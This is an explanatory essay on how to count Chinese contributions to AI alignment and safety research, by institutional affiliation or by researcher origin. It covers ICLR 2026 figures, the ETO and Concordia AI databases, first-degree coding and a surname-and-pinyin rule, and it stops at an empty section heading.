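# Counting Chinese contributions to AI alignment by institution and by researcher origin

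## Two ways to call a paper Chinese

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A typical paper might propose a way to train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, or a test of whether a model misleads the person using it. Definitions vary and sometimes conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that much current research uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes alignment as a leading strand of AI safety research, a wider field that also includes robustness (whether a system holds up under unfamiliar or hostile inputs), evaluation, interpretability and often fairness. Most published counts cover that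 wider field or all of AI.

Like other computer science papers, an alignment paper lists its authors and the university, company or institute where each of them works, sometimes with a city and country. It usually doesn't say where an author grew up, what passport she holds or where she went to university.

There are two ways to decide how much of a paper to credit to China. An affiliation count credits a paper to the countries of the institutions its authors list on it. An origin count credits a paper to the countries its authors come from, regardless of who employs them now. An affiliation count requires only the paper itself, but an origin count also requires biographical information about every author.

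Few sources record where researchers come from, so analysts use the country of the first degree instead. A researcher counts as China-educated if she holds an undergraduate degree from an institution in mainland China. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang define Chinese origin this way in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the newest large study of where AI researchers train and work. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, rightly call the first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". Ma and Yang took researchers' career histories from OpenReview, a website that conferences use to handle submissions and where researchers enter their own education and jobs (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

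### One paper, five authors

Suppose five people at a laboratory in San Francisco write a paper on training language models to admit uncertainty, and all list the laboratory as their affiliation. Three earned their bachelor's degrees in mainland China, one in the United States and one in India.

On an affiliation count, the United States gets the whole paper and China gets nothing, even if all five authors had studied in Beijing. On an origin count that divides the credit equally among authors, China gets three fifths of the paper, and the United States and India get one fifth each. People notice China's gain, but the American loss is larger, from a whole paper to a fifth of one. Other rules for dividing the credit by origin can change the result a good deal.

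If the same five people wrote the same paper at a laboratory in Shanghai, the affiliation count would give one paper to China and none to the United States. The origin count would still give China three fifths of a paper, which is now less than its affiliation credit. An origin count makes China look bigger in practice because far more China-educated researchers work abroad than foreign-educated researchers work in China, not because the method inherently favors China.

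Real author lists at American laboratories show the same split. *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that The Economist analysed the contributors to GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, and found that 15 per cent of them held at least one degree from a Chinese university. An affiliation count would credit those contributors' work at OpenAI to the United States. The 15 per cent figure is not quite an origin count in the sense above either, because it would include people who came to China for a master's or a doctorate after a first degree elsewhere. The China-educated share of the list is therefore at most 15 per cent.

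### Four groups of researchers

One count classifies each author by where she took her first degree, and the other by where she works. Combining the two puts every researcher in one of four groups.

| | Works in China | Works outside China |
|---|---|---|
| **First degree from mainland China** | Those who stayed or returned | Diaspora researchers |
| **First degree from elsewhere** | Foreigners working in China | Everyone else |

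An origin count adds up the top row, and an affiliation count adds up the left-hand column. Both include people who stayed in China or came back to it, and both leave out "everyone else", such as a French graduate at a laboratory in Paris. The difference between the counts therefore depends only on the other two cells, diaspora researchers and foreigners working in China.

A little algebra makes this exact. Write *s* for the share of all researchers in a sample who stayed or returned, *d* for the diaspora share and *f* for the share of foreigners working in China. Then

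origin share − affiliation share = (*s* + *d*) − (*s* + *f*) = *d* − *f*.

The gap between the two counts is the size of the diaspora, *d*, minus the number of foreigners in China, *f*. At NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, 57 per cent of the authors whom Ma and Yang traced were China-educated and 41 per cent worked in China, so the diaspora exceeded the foreigners by about 16 per cent of the sample. If *d* and *f* were equal, the two counts would give the same total but credit China with different people, so equal totals would not show that nobody had moved.

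In AI, the two groups are far from equal in size, and the diaspora accounts for nearly all of the gap. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one American researcher had moved to China.

The algebra is about people, and its results do not convert directly into figures for papers, even at the same conference, because authors do not carry equal weight in a count of papers. A researcher with ten papers in a year counts for more than a colleague with one, and a share of a two-author paper is worth more than a share of a forty-author paper.

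Researchers also move between cells. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for his doctorate, where he was lead author on several widely cited papers. In 2023, as Sheehan and Zhuang recount, he went back to China to found Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. He was a diaspora researcher in Pittsburgh and is now a returnee, meaning a researcher from China who studied or worked abroad and then took up work in China. He Kaiming moved in the opposite direction. After Tsinghua and a doctorate in Hong Kong, he joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and his co-authors wrote the paper on ResNet, a neural network design that nearly all generative AI models draw on. He now holds a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

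An origin count treats both men as Chinese on every paper. An affiliation count uses the institution listed on the paper, so it counts Yang's Pittsburgh papers as American and anything he writes at Moonshot as Chinese. A country's affiliation share can therefore rise because its emigrants come home, even if the same people are doing the research. Its origin share rises only when more of the people in the sample come from that country.

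The labels in the table are slightly too simple. A woman from Chengdu who took her first degree in Toronto and now works in Shanghai would ordinarily be called a returnee, but the first-degree test counts her as a foreigner working in China. A first degree from a Hong Kong university does not make a researcher China-educated, because the definition covers only the mainland, but an affiliation count may include Hong Kong in China, list it separately, or do both in different tables.

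### The ICLR 2026 figures

In spring 2026, affiliation figures went viral, and the public reaction conflated the two counts. The figures covered the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, which met in Rio de Janeiro that April. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a Ukrainian computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, analysed the more than 5,000 accepted papers and charted the 50 institutions with the most.

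Ling reported in *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, for the South China Morning Post that May, that mainland institutions held about 44 per cent of the total among those 50, and American institutions about 32 per cent. Tsinghua came first with 332 papers, followed by three other mainland universities. Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT each had roughly half of Tsinghua's number.

All of these figures are based on affiliation. Lopushanskyy gave each institution on a paper one full credit, however many others were listed. When he instead split one credit among a paper's institutions, mainland China had 28.1 per cent and the United States 28.3, according to the longer version of the article reprinted in The Star as *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*. China therefore leads comfortably under the first rule but is about level with the United States under the second. Neither the 44 per cent nor the 28.1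 per cent figure shows where any author studied.

Some social media users then added Hong Kong's 7.7 per cent to China's 44 and concluded that China had contributed more than half of all the papers at the conference. The sum is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the resulting 51.7 per cent is a share of credits among 50 institutions. It leaves out every institution below the fiftieth and counts a paper by Tsinghua and a Hong Kong university twice. Still, adding Hong Kong keeps the count based on institutional addresses. It only widens the definition of "China", which is a defensible choice if one declares it.

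One user, who described himself as a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, went further. He wrote that if you also count Singapore as mostly Chinese and add the many Chinese-American researchers in the United States, "AI research is basically a Chinese racket". Ling notes that he was partly joking, but the counting is also wrong. Singapore is another country, and the only reason to count its universities as Chinese is the ancestry of many of the people there, which applies a criterion about people to whole institutions. Adding Chinese-American researchers ignores addresses altogether, because their addresses are American and their papers are already counted in the American 32 per cent.

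Two papers can show the effect of the mixture. The San Francisco paper discussed earlier has five authors, three of them educated in China. The second paper, from a university in Beijing, also has five authors, four educated in China and one who graduated from a German university.

| Way of counting | Credit to China | Credit elsewhere | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By affiliation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
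| By origin | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Affiliation, plus the diaspora | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The mixed count credits China with the whole Beijing paper because of its address, and with three fifths of the San Francisco paper because of its authors. The United States also gets full credit for the San Francisco paper, so two papers add up to 2.6. Subtracting the three fifths from the United States corrects the total, but China's 1.6 is still higher than either proper count allows. It includes everyone who studied in China *or* works there, three of the four cells in the table, instead of applying a single test of what makes a researcher Chinese. The German graduate counts as Chinese because of his address, and the San Francisco authors because of their degrees.

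The term "Chinese-American" includes people born and educated in California, whom an origin count based on first degrees would credit to the United States. Adding them to China's total means using another test, ancestry, which doesn't show where a person learned to do research.

Looser mistakes are also common. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) put Chinese institutions at about 40 per cent of the author affiliations on poster papers, the ordinary kind, and about 30 per cent on the 4 per cent of papers that earned a talk. American institutions had about 30 per cent on posters and 40 per cent on talks. Forty per cent is the largest share of any country but not a majority, so "most" overstates it. "Written in China" may also suggest that the authors are Chinese, but the figure covers only the institutions they named.

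All these numbers describe machine learning in general, of which alignment is a small part. People who ask about China's share of alignment research often also want to know about idea flow, meaning the use in one place of a method, result or dataset first developed in another. If a laboratory in London adopts the training method from the San Francisco paper, the method has moved from California to England, but an origin count could suggest that a Chinese idea has reached the West. If one of the three authors had instead worked out the method as a student in Beijing, the idea would have come from China, and the origin count would still be three fifths. An affiliation count at least locates the work, but a Beijing paper that nobody in the West reads adds as much to China's total as one that every Western laboratory uses. It is therefore unclear whether either count shows if alignment ideas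 move from China to the West.

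## Institutional affiliation: employer, owner and place of work

An author's affiliation is the institution she lists beside her name on a particular paper, even if she later changes jobs. To assign that affiliation to a country, an analyst can use either the country of the institution's owner or the country where the author works. These are nearly always the same at a university, but they often differ at a company with laboratories on several continents. "Affiliation" can therefore mean the institution named on the paper, the owner's country or the city where the author works.

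### A Microsoft laboratory in Beijing and a ByteDance team in America

Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory where He Kaiming and his colleagues wrote the ResNet paper, has an American owner and staff who work in China. Its Societal AI team does alignment research. The team wrote one preprint with the International Digital Economy Academy, a Chinese institute, on combining a library of safety guidelines with users' prompts to a language model, and another with the University of Science and Technology of China on controlling the misuse of AI in chemistry.

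ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the opposite case. Researchers on its Responsible AI team, working in the United States, have published on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, and on watermarking the text that models produce. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed one of the unlearning papers among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023.

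Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, included both Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's team among 11 key Chinese research groups in its 2024 survey, *The State of AI Safety in China*. But it left ByteDance off its map of where the groups are, explaining in a footnote that researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work.

| | Name on the paper | Owner's country | Author's workplace |
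|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Societal AI team | Microsoft Research Asia | United States | Beijing |
| ByteDance's Responsible AI team | ByteDance | China | United States |

Concordia AI's list makes sense as a guide to whom to talk to about AI safety in China, but it has a problem as a count. It includes Microsoft's laboratory because of its location and ByteDance's team because of its owner, so a group qualifies if either its location or its owner is Chinese. An American list on the same terms would also include both groups. The overlap is only two groups out of 11, but anyone who compares the lists should use a single criterion for both.

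The choice matters less for papers with several institutions. The chemistry preprint lists a Chinese university, so if each country with an author receives full credit, China gets credit however one classifies Microsoft. The classification only affects whether the United States gets credit too. For a paper written solely by Microsoft's Beijing staff, it would determine which of the two countries gets the credit.

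The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University that counts AI safety papers by country, uses software to decide such cases. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus, the database of more than 280 million scholarly articles behind its counts, the software reads the affiliation text on an article, matches it to a known organisation and looks up the organisation's country in ROR, a public registry of research organisations. If the organisation is not in the registry, a model supplies a country from the available data. If that also fails, the country field stays blank, as it does for 28 per cent of the distinct organisations in the database.

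ETO assigns a paper to a country based on the author's organisation, not where the author works. It lists Microsoft under the United States, with 326 AI safety papers between 2019 and 2024. If a researcher in Beijing writes only "Microsoft" on her paper, it would count as American. If she writes "Microsoft Research Asia", the result depends on whether the software treats the laboratory as a separate organisation, because ETO does not link subsidiaries to their parents. ETO also gives "Google UK" as an example of a name that its software should recognise as Google, so a London researcher's paper could count as American if the match succeeds.

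### Hong Kong, and authors with two addresses

ETO and Concordia AI handle Hong Kong differently. ETO uses "country" for anything with its own code in the international standard for country codes, and it warns that special administrative regions such as Hong Kong and Macau may or may not appear separately in its data. Concordia AI's survey of Chinese safety research is more inclusive. It covers work led by Ma Yi, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, on language-model designs whose inner workings can be understood mathematically.

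It also covers a team with members from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, which is on the mainland. Sorting institutions by searching their names for "Hong Kong" will wrongly place that campus in Hong Kong.

Many academics list two affiliations, such as a university and a company, or a home institution and one they are visiting. ETO records all of them. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the online tool that presents the counts, an article counts for each country in which at least one author has an affiliation. A paper written alone by a professor who lists posts in Beijing and London therefore counts once for China and once for Britain. This method, called whole counting, gives each country full credit, while fractional counting would divide the credit between them.

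One way to avoid double credit is to assign each paper to the organisation that led the work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, does this by using a language model to check each possible affiliation and choose a primary one. A paper by university researchers with a single Google DeepMind co-author is not credited to DeepMind. Fellowship programmes, however, count as the host organisation even if the paper mentions them only in the acknowledgements. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, comes first with 48 papers, ahead of the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. A count based strictly on listed affiliations would leave out of MATS's total any paper on which the fellows listed only a university.

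This rule probably gives a better picture of who organises alignment research, but it requires a judgement about every paper. ETO's rule needs only the list of addresses, which makes it practical for tens of thousands of articles.

### The Emerging Technology Observatory's count

For 2019 to 2024, ETO found 11,829 AI safety papers with at least one author at an American organisation (21 per cent of the world total) and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation (12 per cent). Germany was third with 5 per cent. A paper with authors in both the United States and China counts towards both figures, and one with ten authors in China counts once for China.

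Only some of these papers are about alignment. ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Alignment with human values and intentions is one of ten kinds of work that ordinarily qualify. The others include explainability, undesired bias, protection against malicious inputs, and research on how AI systems coordinate with people. A paper on why a hospital's image classifier fails on scans from a new machine could count. Abstract arguments about what fairness means don't count, and neither does most research on protecting private data in machine learning. ETO made the definition broad on purpose and tells readers with a narrower idea of safety that its figures may not describe the research they have in mind.

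ETO trained a classifier because there were too many candidate papers to read. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these, and the two readings agreed 75 per cent of the time, which shows that the boundary is unclear even to people who have the definition. When ETO tested the classifier against its readers' labels, the classifier found 80 per cent of the papers labelled as safety research, and 73 per cent of the papers it tagged as safety research had that label.

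The classifier may be less accurate over the whole database. ETO drew part of its sample from conferences and workshops close to AI safety, but safety papers are only about 2 per cent of all AI research. When nearly all papers are about something else, even a small error rate on those papers produces many false positives, which inflate the totals. These errors distort the comparison between countries only if they are more common for some countries than for others.

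ETO also gives figures for highly cited papers, defined as the most-cited 10 per cent of each year's papers. The United States has a 30 per cent share of these and China 16 per cent. The American lead is barely larger in this group than overall, at 1.79 times as many papers as China compared with 1.75. Both countries have a larger share of highly cited papers than of all papers, perhaps because highly cited papers more often have authors in several countries, or because their records are more complete. The American lead is clearer in citations per paper, which average 48.1 for the United States and 35.5 for China.

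The ranking of institutions is closer than the ranking of countries. Carnegie Mellon has the most papers, 646, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Among highly cited papers, Tsinghua comes first with 145 and Carnegie Mellon second with 126.

The notes to these tables misleadingly say that some articles "lack information about author nationality", but ETO has data on authors' employers, not their nationality. An early summary of the results, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, likewise refers to "American authors" and "Chinese authors". A reader could easily take the 12 per cent for a count by origin and conclude that people from China write an eighth of the world's AI safety papers, but the figure leaves out the diaspora. The next summary, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, uses the better phrase "Chinese-affiliated authors".

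### Has the American share really halved?

ETO has published its AI safety count three times, each covering six years.

| Years covered | All safety papers | US share | Chinese share | US share, highly cited | Chinese share, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

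(The last total follows from dividing each country's papers by its share.)

The table shows the American share falling by almost half while China's stays level, but part of the American fall comes from a change in the data. ETO overhauled the underlying database in October 2025. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes new software for matching authors to organisations, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected existing ones. ETO cautioned that some publication counts had fallen as a result. It also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial index, and lost roughly 7 per cent of its publications, though it found the loss fairly even across regions and fields.

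The overhaul affected the American figure. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American papers for 2018 to 2023. The newest edition drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so this change should have raised the total, but it fell to 11,829. Some American papers from years that ETO had already counted must have been assigned to another country by the new software, dropped from the database, or no longer classed as safety research.

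If the revision had kept the 13,500 papers, they would make up 24 per cent of the new total instead of 21. The revision therefore accounts for about three points of the nine-point drop, and perhaps more. No one can say exactly how much until ETO reruns the older years with the new software and publishes the results.

The earlier drop, from 40 to 30 per cent, is harder to attribute to revision, since ETO's log of major changes shows no comparable overhaul between those editions. American papers rose by about 1,500 and the world total by 15,000, so only about one in ten of the additional papers had an American author. Missing addresses could partly explain this, because ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. But about 12 per cent of the additional papers were Chinese, in line with China's usual share, so the gaps would have to affect American papers more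 than Chinese ones. Faster growth in the rest of the world is the simpler explanation.

Growth rates within one edition are better evidence than a comparison between editions, because ETO processed all the years in an edition the same way. In the newest edition, American output grew by 66 per cent from 2019 to 2024, Chinese output by 365 per cent, and Indian output by 1,481 per cent from a small base. China seems to be catching up with the United States in AI safety papers written in English. Its share of the world total has stayed at 12 per cent because the field has grown about as fast as Chinese output. How far the American share has fallen is uncertain. Part of the drop from 40 to 30 to 21 per cent comes from a change of software, so a chart showing the three figures as a single trend would be misleading.

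### Concordia AI's database

Concordia AI counts a much narrower range of work, only papers and preprints on what it calls frontier AI, chiefly large general-purpose models and AI systems for scientific research. This excludes many safety papers that experiment on smaller models. The survey also leaves out work on autonomous weapons and on AI security, meaning the protection of a company's models and data from theft. The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, covers both safety and security, so a search for it would return a good deal of work that Concordia AI excludes.

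The database's narrower scope makes it a closer measure of alignment research than ETO's count. Concordia AI sorts the papers by research direction, and the largest group in the 2024 survey was alignment, which it defines as controlling the propensities of AI systems and making their actions beneficial to society. Few papers tried to interpret the internals of frontier models.

The survey found an average of nearly 15 papers a month in the half-year to May 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports full-year averages of about 7 papers a month in 2023 and 18 in 2024. ETO's broader count of 6,772 Chinese papers over six years averages 94 a month. Even at its 2024 pace, the frontier literature was less than a fifth of Chinese AI safety research under the broad definition, so respectable sources can support calling the field either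 large or small.

According to the review, interest may have levelled off during 2024, because the monthly number of papers held steady through the year. The number has since risen again. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its survey on 14 July, according to its *AI Safety in China* newsletter. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the survey's main figures as 57 papers in April 2026, against around 36 in June 2025. These are counts for single months, which conference deadlines can raise or lower, whereas the figures for 2023 and 2024 are averages. But 57 is three times the 2024 average, which a busy month alone is unlikely to explain.

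#### Which papers qualify as Chinese

Concordia AI has described its rule for which papers belong in its database in two ways. In 2024 it described them as papers "with substantial contribution from Chinese authors", and later, in the review of the year, as papers "by Chinese institutions". Read literally, the earlier wording describes a count by researcher origin and the later one a count by institutional affiliation.

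Concordia AI leaves the details to a guide attached to the database, and neither phrase includes a threshold. Judging by the examples in the 2024 survey, though, "Chinese authors" most likely meant authors at Chinese institutions. The notable papers the survey describes come from universities, institutes and companies in mainland China or Hong Kong, or from Chinese-owned ByteDance. Some are joint work with people elsewhere, and one comes from an international team that included a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. None qualifies merely because its authors grew up or studied in China. It is therefore safest to treat the database as a count by affiliation, in which ownership or location can make an institution Chinese. The length of the list also depends on how much an institution had to contribute, since a rule that admits any paper with one Chinese address would include more papers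 than one that requires a Chinese team to have led the work.

Concordia AI identifies research groups by the last two or three names on each paper, which it calls anchor authors, because in computer science the senior people who guided a project are usually listed last. A group counts as "key" if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three papers in the database. The method suits university laboratories, where professors are listed last on their students' papers. It can misidentify who led the work on papers from companies or large collaborations that order names differently, and it leaves out a group with only two papers, even if both are excellent.

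The number of key groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024 because Concordia AI had tightened its criteria for inclusion. By December it had risen to 24. Concordia AI suggests that more researchers were making frontier safety a main focus of their work. The longer period covered by the database, 20 months in December compared with 13 in May, may also have contributed. If the threshold of three papers applied to the whole period both times, a professor who steadily published two papers a year would have fallen short in May but qualified in December.

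The 2026 edition lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten. The number of key groups has grown by a sixth since the end of 2024, while the number of papers has about tripled. Either the established groups publish far more than before, or many papers now come from teams that haven't reached the threshold for a key group.

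Concordia AI's database cannot show China's share of frontier safety research, because it contains no American or British papers. Dividing its 18 papers a month by another organisation's world total would mix two definitions of safety and possibly two rules for counting a paper as Chinese.

### Chinese-language papers, missing addresses and unpublished work

ETO includes an article only if it has an English title or abstract, which excludes Chinese-language papers with neither. Its coverage of journals published in China has also worsened because ETO, like many other organisations outside the country, can no longer obtain the data. ETO advises particular caution with its Chinese figures and says that its Almanac cannot support definitive conclusions about China's overall research output. English is the working language of the major machine-learning conferences, so the gap in coverage is probably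 smaller for technical alignment papers than for writing on AI ethics or standards, but ETO has no figure for either.

Missing addresses lower every country's share, because ETO counts a paper with no recorded affiliation in the world total but assigns it to no country. Across the whole database, 21 per cent of articles have no author data. In AI safety, the ten leading countries have about 31,800 papers, less than 60 per cent of the world total of 56,000, even though some papers are counted more than once because their authors work in several countries. The rest come from smaller countries or have no country on record. China's 12 per cent is its share of all safety papers, including those with no known country. Of the 31,800 papers counted for the ten leading countries, China has 21 per cent and the United States 37 per cent. The ratio between the two countries is the same in both calculations,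 so it is a better guide than either percentage, provided that addresses are missing about as often for American papers as for Chinese ones.

Unpublished work is the hardest gap to judge. ETO notes that companies and armed forces may never write up their research, and it cannot estimate how much there is. Chinese companies disclose little even about tests on products they have released. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 of the models had published safety results that could be matched to them, and only nine had such results by launch day. For 813 models there was no safety disclosure, although the companies may have run tests in private.

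A company that publishes no test results may still publish research, as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba do. Even so, the SemiAnalysis figures make it risky to infer from a short publication list that a Chinese laboratory does little safety work. The same caution applies in the United States, where companies also keep some of their alignment research private. Without knowing which country's laboratories withhold more, one cannot say whether publication counts overstate or understate China's relative contribution.

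## Researcher origin: first degree, birthplace and surname

An analyst counting researchers by origin has to look up where each author comes from or infer it from what the paper shows about them, which is often only a name. She first has to decide whether "from China" refers to birthplace, citizenship, ethnicity or education, since these often differ for people who move between countries.

*Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities* (2020), a study of which scientists journalists mention by name, treats ethnicity, race and nationality as related but separate. Ethnicity reflects a person's origin and cultural background, which can often be inferred from their name. Nationality is a tie to a country and changes more easily than ethnicity when people migrate.

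Four invented researchers show how far these meanings can diverge. Lan moved from Harbin to Melbourne with her parents when she was ten, became an Australian citizen, and took her first degree in Melbourne and her doctorate at Stanford. Marek, a Pole from Kraków, moved to Beijing at 18 for a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and later earned a doctorate in Zurich. Grace, a San Franciscan whose parents came from Guangdong, studied at Berkeley and then did her doctorate at Peking University. Sung-ho belongs to China's ethnic Korean minority, grew up in the Chinese city of Yanji and holds a Chinese passport. He studied at a university in Changchun and then did his doctorate in Pittsburgh.

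| | Birthplace | Citizenship | Ethnicity | First degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan | China | Australia | Chinese | Australia | United States |
| Marek | Poland | Poland | Polish | China | Switzerland |
| Grace | United States | United States | Chinese | United States | China |
| Sung-ho | China | China | Korean | China | United States |

Two of the four researchers count as Chinese by birthplace, two by ethnicity and two by first degree, but the pair is different each time. Only Sung-ho counts as Chinese by citizenship, and only Grace by doctoral training.

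Published counts define origin in different ways. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) groups people who earn AI-relevant doctorates in the United States by citizenship, and reports that nearly half are not US citizens. A professor from Shanghai who became a US citizen thirty years ago would count as American under that definition. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a count of Chinese citizens excludes emigrants once they become citizens of another country, even if they never move again.

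*Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, groups "foreign-born or foreign-educated" researchers together and refers to their "probable country of origin". The category is wide because a researcher needs to meet only one of the two conditions. If all four invented researchers worked in the United States, Lan, Marek and Sung-ho would clearly belong to it. Grace, who grew up there, might too if a foreign doctorate counts as foreign education.

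### Coding by first degree

The best-known counts of AI researchers by origin use the country of the first degree. MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, adopted this measure for its Global AI Talent Tracker, whose data Sheehan and Zhuang later reused. The first edition, *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), covered researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 and treated the country where each had been an undergraduate as their origin. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) applied the same rule to NeurIPS 2022.

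A first degree is easy to find on websites and CVs, and researchers usually earn it before they move abroad. MacroPolo found that most foreign researchers at American institutions first came to the country for graduate school, so coding people by their doctorates would count many of them as American.

MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a study of NeurIPS 2018, used the location of an author's high school where it was available and the undergraduate institution otherwise. This probably gives the right origin for more people than using the undergraduate institution alone, but it applies two tests within one sample, so two authors with identical histories can receive different origins because only one of them mentions her high school online.

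Lan, who left China before university, counts as Australian, just as the woman from Chengdu who studied in Toronto counted as a foreigner. MacroPolo acknowledges that it counted a Chinese-born researcher with an American first degree as American-born unless the team found her high school, and that this may have lowered the Chinese share slightly. The method makes the opposite mistake with Marek, who counts as Chinese because he spent four years at Tsinghua.

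Among AI researchers abroad, people who left China before university probably outnumber foreigners who took a whole first degree in China, so counting by first degree is more likely to understate Chinese origin than to overstate it. The error will also change over time. If more Chinese families send their children to foreign universities at 18, the China-educated share will fall even if just as many researchers grew up in China.

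The labels on these figures often go beyond what a degree can show. MacroPolo describes people who work outside the country of their first degree as "immigrants or foreign nationals". That would include an American who went to college in Toronto and then returned to Chicago to work. The 2019 study calls its Chinese group "Chinese-born", although the evidence for many of them was their university, not their birthplace.

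The Economist used a looser test for the contributors to GPT-5, counting anyone with at least one Chinese degree at any level. This test also includes Grace, but not Lan. It makes national shares harder to compare because one person can count towards several countries. Sung-ho, who has a Chinese bachelor's degree and an American doctorate, would count towards both, so the percentages could add up to well over 100. The test is a reasonable measure of how many people have studied at Chinese universities, but not a substitute for measuring origin.

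### The surname-and-pinyin rule

Looking up CVs works for a few hundred authors. For hundreds of thousands of papers, some analysts use names instead, because a computer can sort them. Xie and Freeman (2020), in *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science*, developed a rule of this kind for Scopus, a large database of academic papers. It has three steps:

1. Look for the author's surname on a list of the most common Chinese surnames, which China's Ministry of Public Security publishes. The surnames on it cover 84.8 per cent of the mainland population.
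2. Check whether the given name follows the spelling rules of Hanyu Pinyin, the mainland's system for writing Chinese in Latin letters.
3. Check the address. If both names pass and the author writes from outside China, the rule classes her as a diaspora researcher.

The rule relies largely on given names to distinguish people from the mainland from other people of Chinese descent. It codes Jianguo Xie as mainland-born and John Xie as born elsewhere, on the assumption that parents on the mainland almost always choose Chinese given names and parents abroad often choose local ones. The rule also uses the spelling of the surname. The surname 谢 is Xie in mainland pinyin but usually Hsieh in Taiwan, so an author called Hsieh is not coded as mainland-born.

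Xie and Freeman (2023) adapted the rule in a later study, *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*, because the files that Scopus lets users download in bulk give only the initial of each given name, and "J. Xie" could be Jianguo or John. They applied the surname test to all the papers with American addresses. They applied the pinyin test to random samples of 2,000 papers from each of four groups, such as papers with only American addresses and papers with both American and Chinese ones, and scaled up the results. Surnames alone flagged 30.8 per cent of the papers with only American addresses. The pinyin test reduced that to about 27 per cent, so roughly one flagged paper in nine had no author whose full name looked mainland Chinese.

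Xie and Freeman name the rule's main errors. It misses people from China who have taken a non-Chinese name or whose surnames are too rare for the ministry's list. It wrongly includes people of Chinese descent from other countries whose parents gave them Chinese given names. The approach also depends on names that stand out in the country where the person works. It would fail for Irish scientists in the United States, where a John O'Leary could be an immigrant or a Bostonian whose family arrived in 1850.

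The ministry's list seems to miss a much smaller share of researchers than the roughly 15 per cent of the mainland population whose surnames it omits. Xie and Freeman found that only 1.8 per cent of authors with addresses in China lacked a typical Chinese surname and given name. In a random sample of 50 of these, 58 per cent had non-Chinese names and 28 per cent had rare Chinese ones, so rare Chinese names accounted for only about half a per cent of all authors in China. The share is probably this low because many characters have the same Latin spelling. The common surname 于 and the much rarer 喻 both become Yu, so a researcher called 喻 still passes the test.

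To check whether the rule had wrongly classed people as diaspora, Xie and Freeman used ORCID, a registry in which researchers keep their own records. They matched 259 of the researchers classed as diaspora, but only 43 of these had entered where they took their bachelor's degree. Forty named a mainland institution and one named a Hong Kong university. Xie and Freeman also looked up a group of leading materials scientists whom the rule had flagged. All had studied in China as undergraduates, and their online CVs confirmed that they were born there.

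These checks support using the rule to find China-educated people, but the evidence is limited. With 43 cases, 93 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 81 and 98 per cent, and people who fill in their ORCID records may differ from those who don't. ORCID doesn't record birthplace, so the check compares one proxy with another. The most important limitation is that the check covers only people the rule had flagged, so it can't show how many others the rule missed.

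Of the four invented researchers, the surname rule would identify only Lan as Chinese, provided she still publishes under her Chinese name. That matches her birthplace, but the first-degree test classifies her as Australian. The surname rule would miss Marek and Sung-ho, the two who were educated in China. The two methods may produce similar totals for a large group, but they measure different things.

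### Error rates in recent studies

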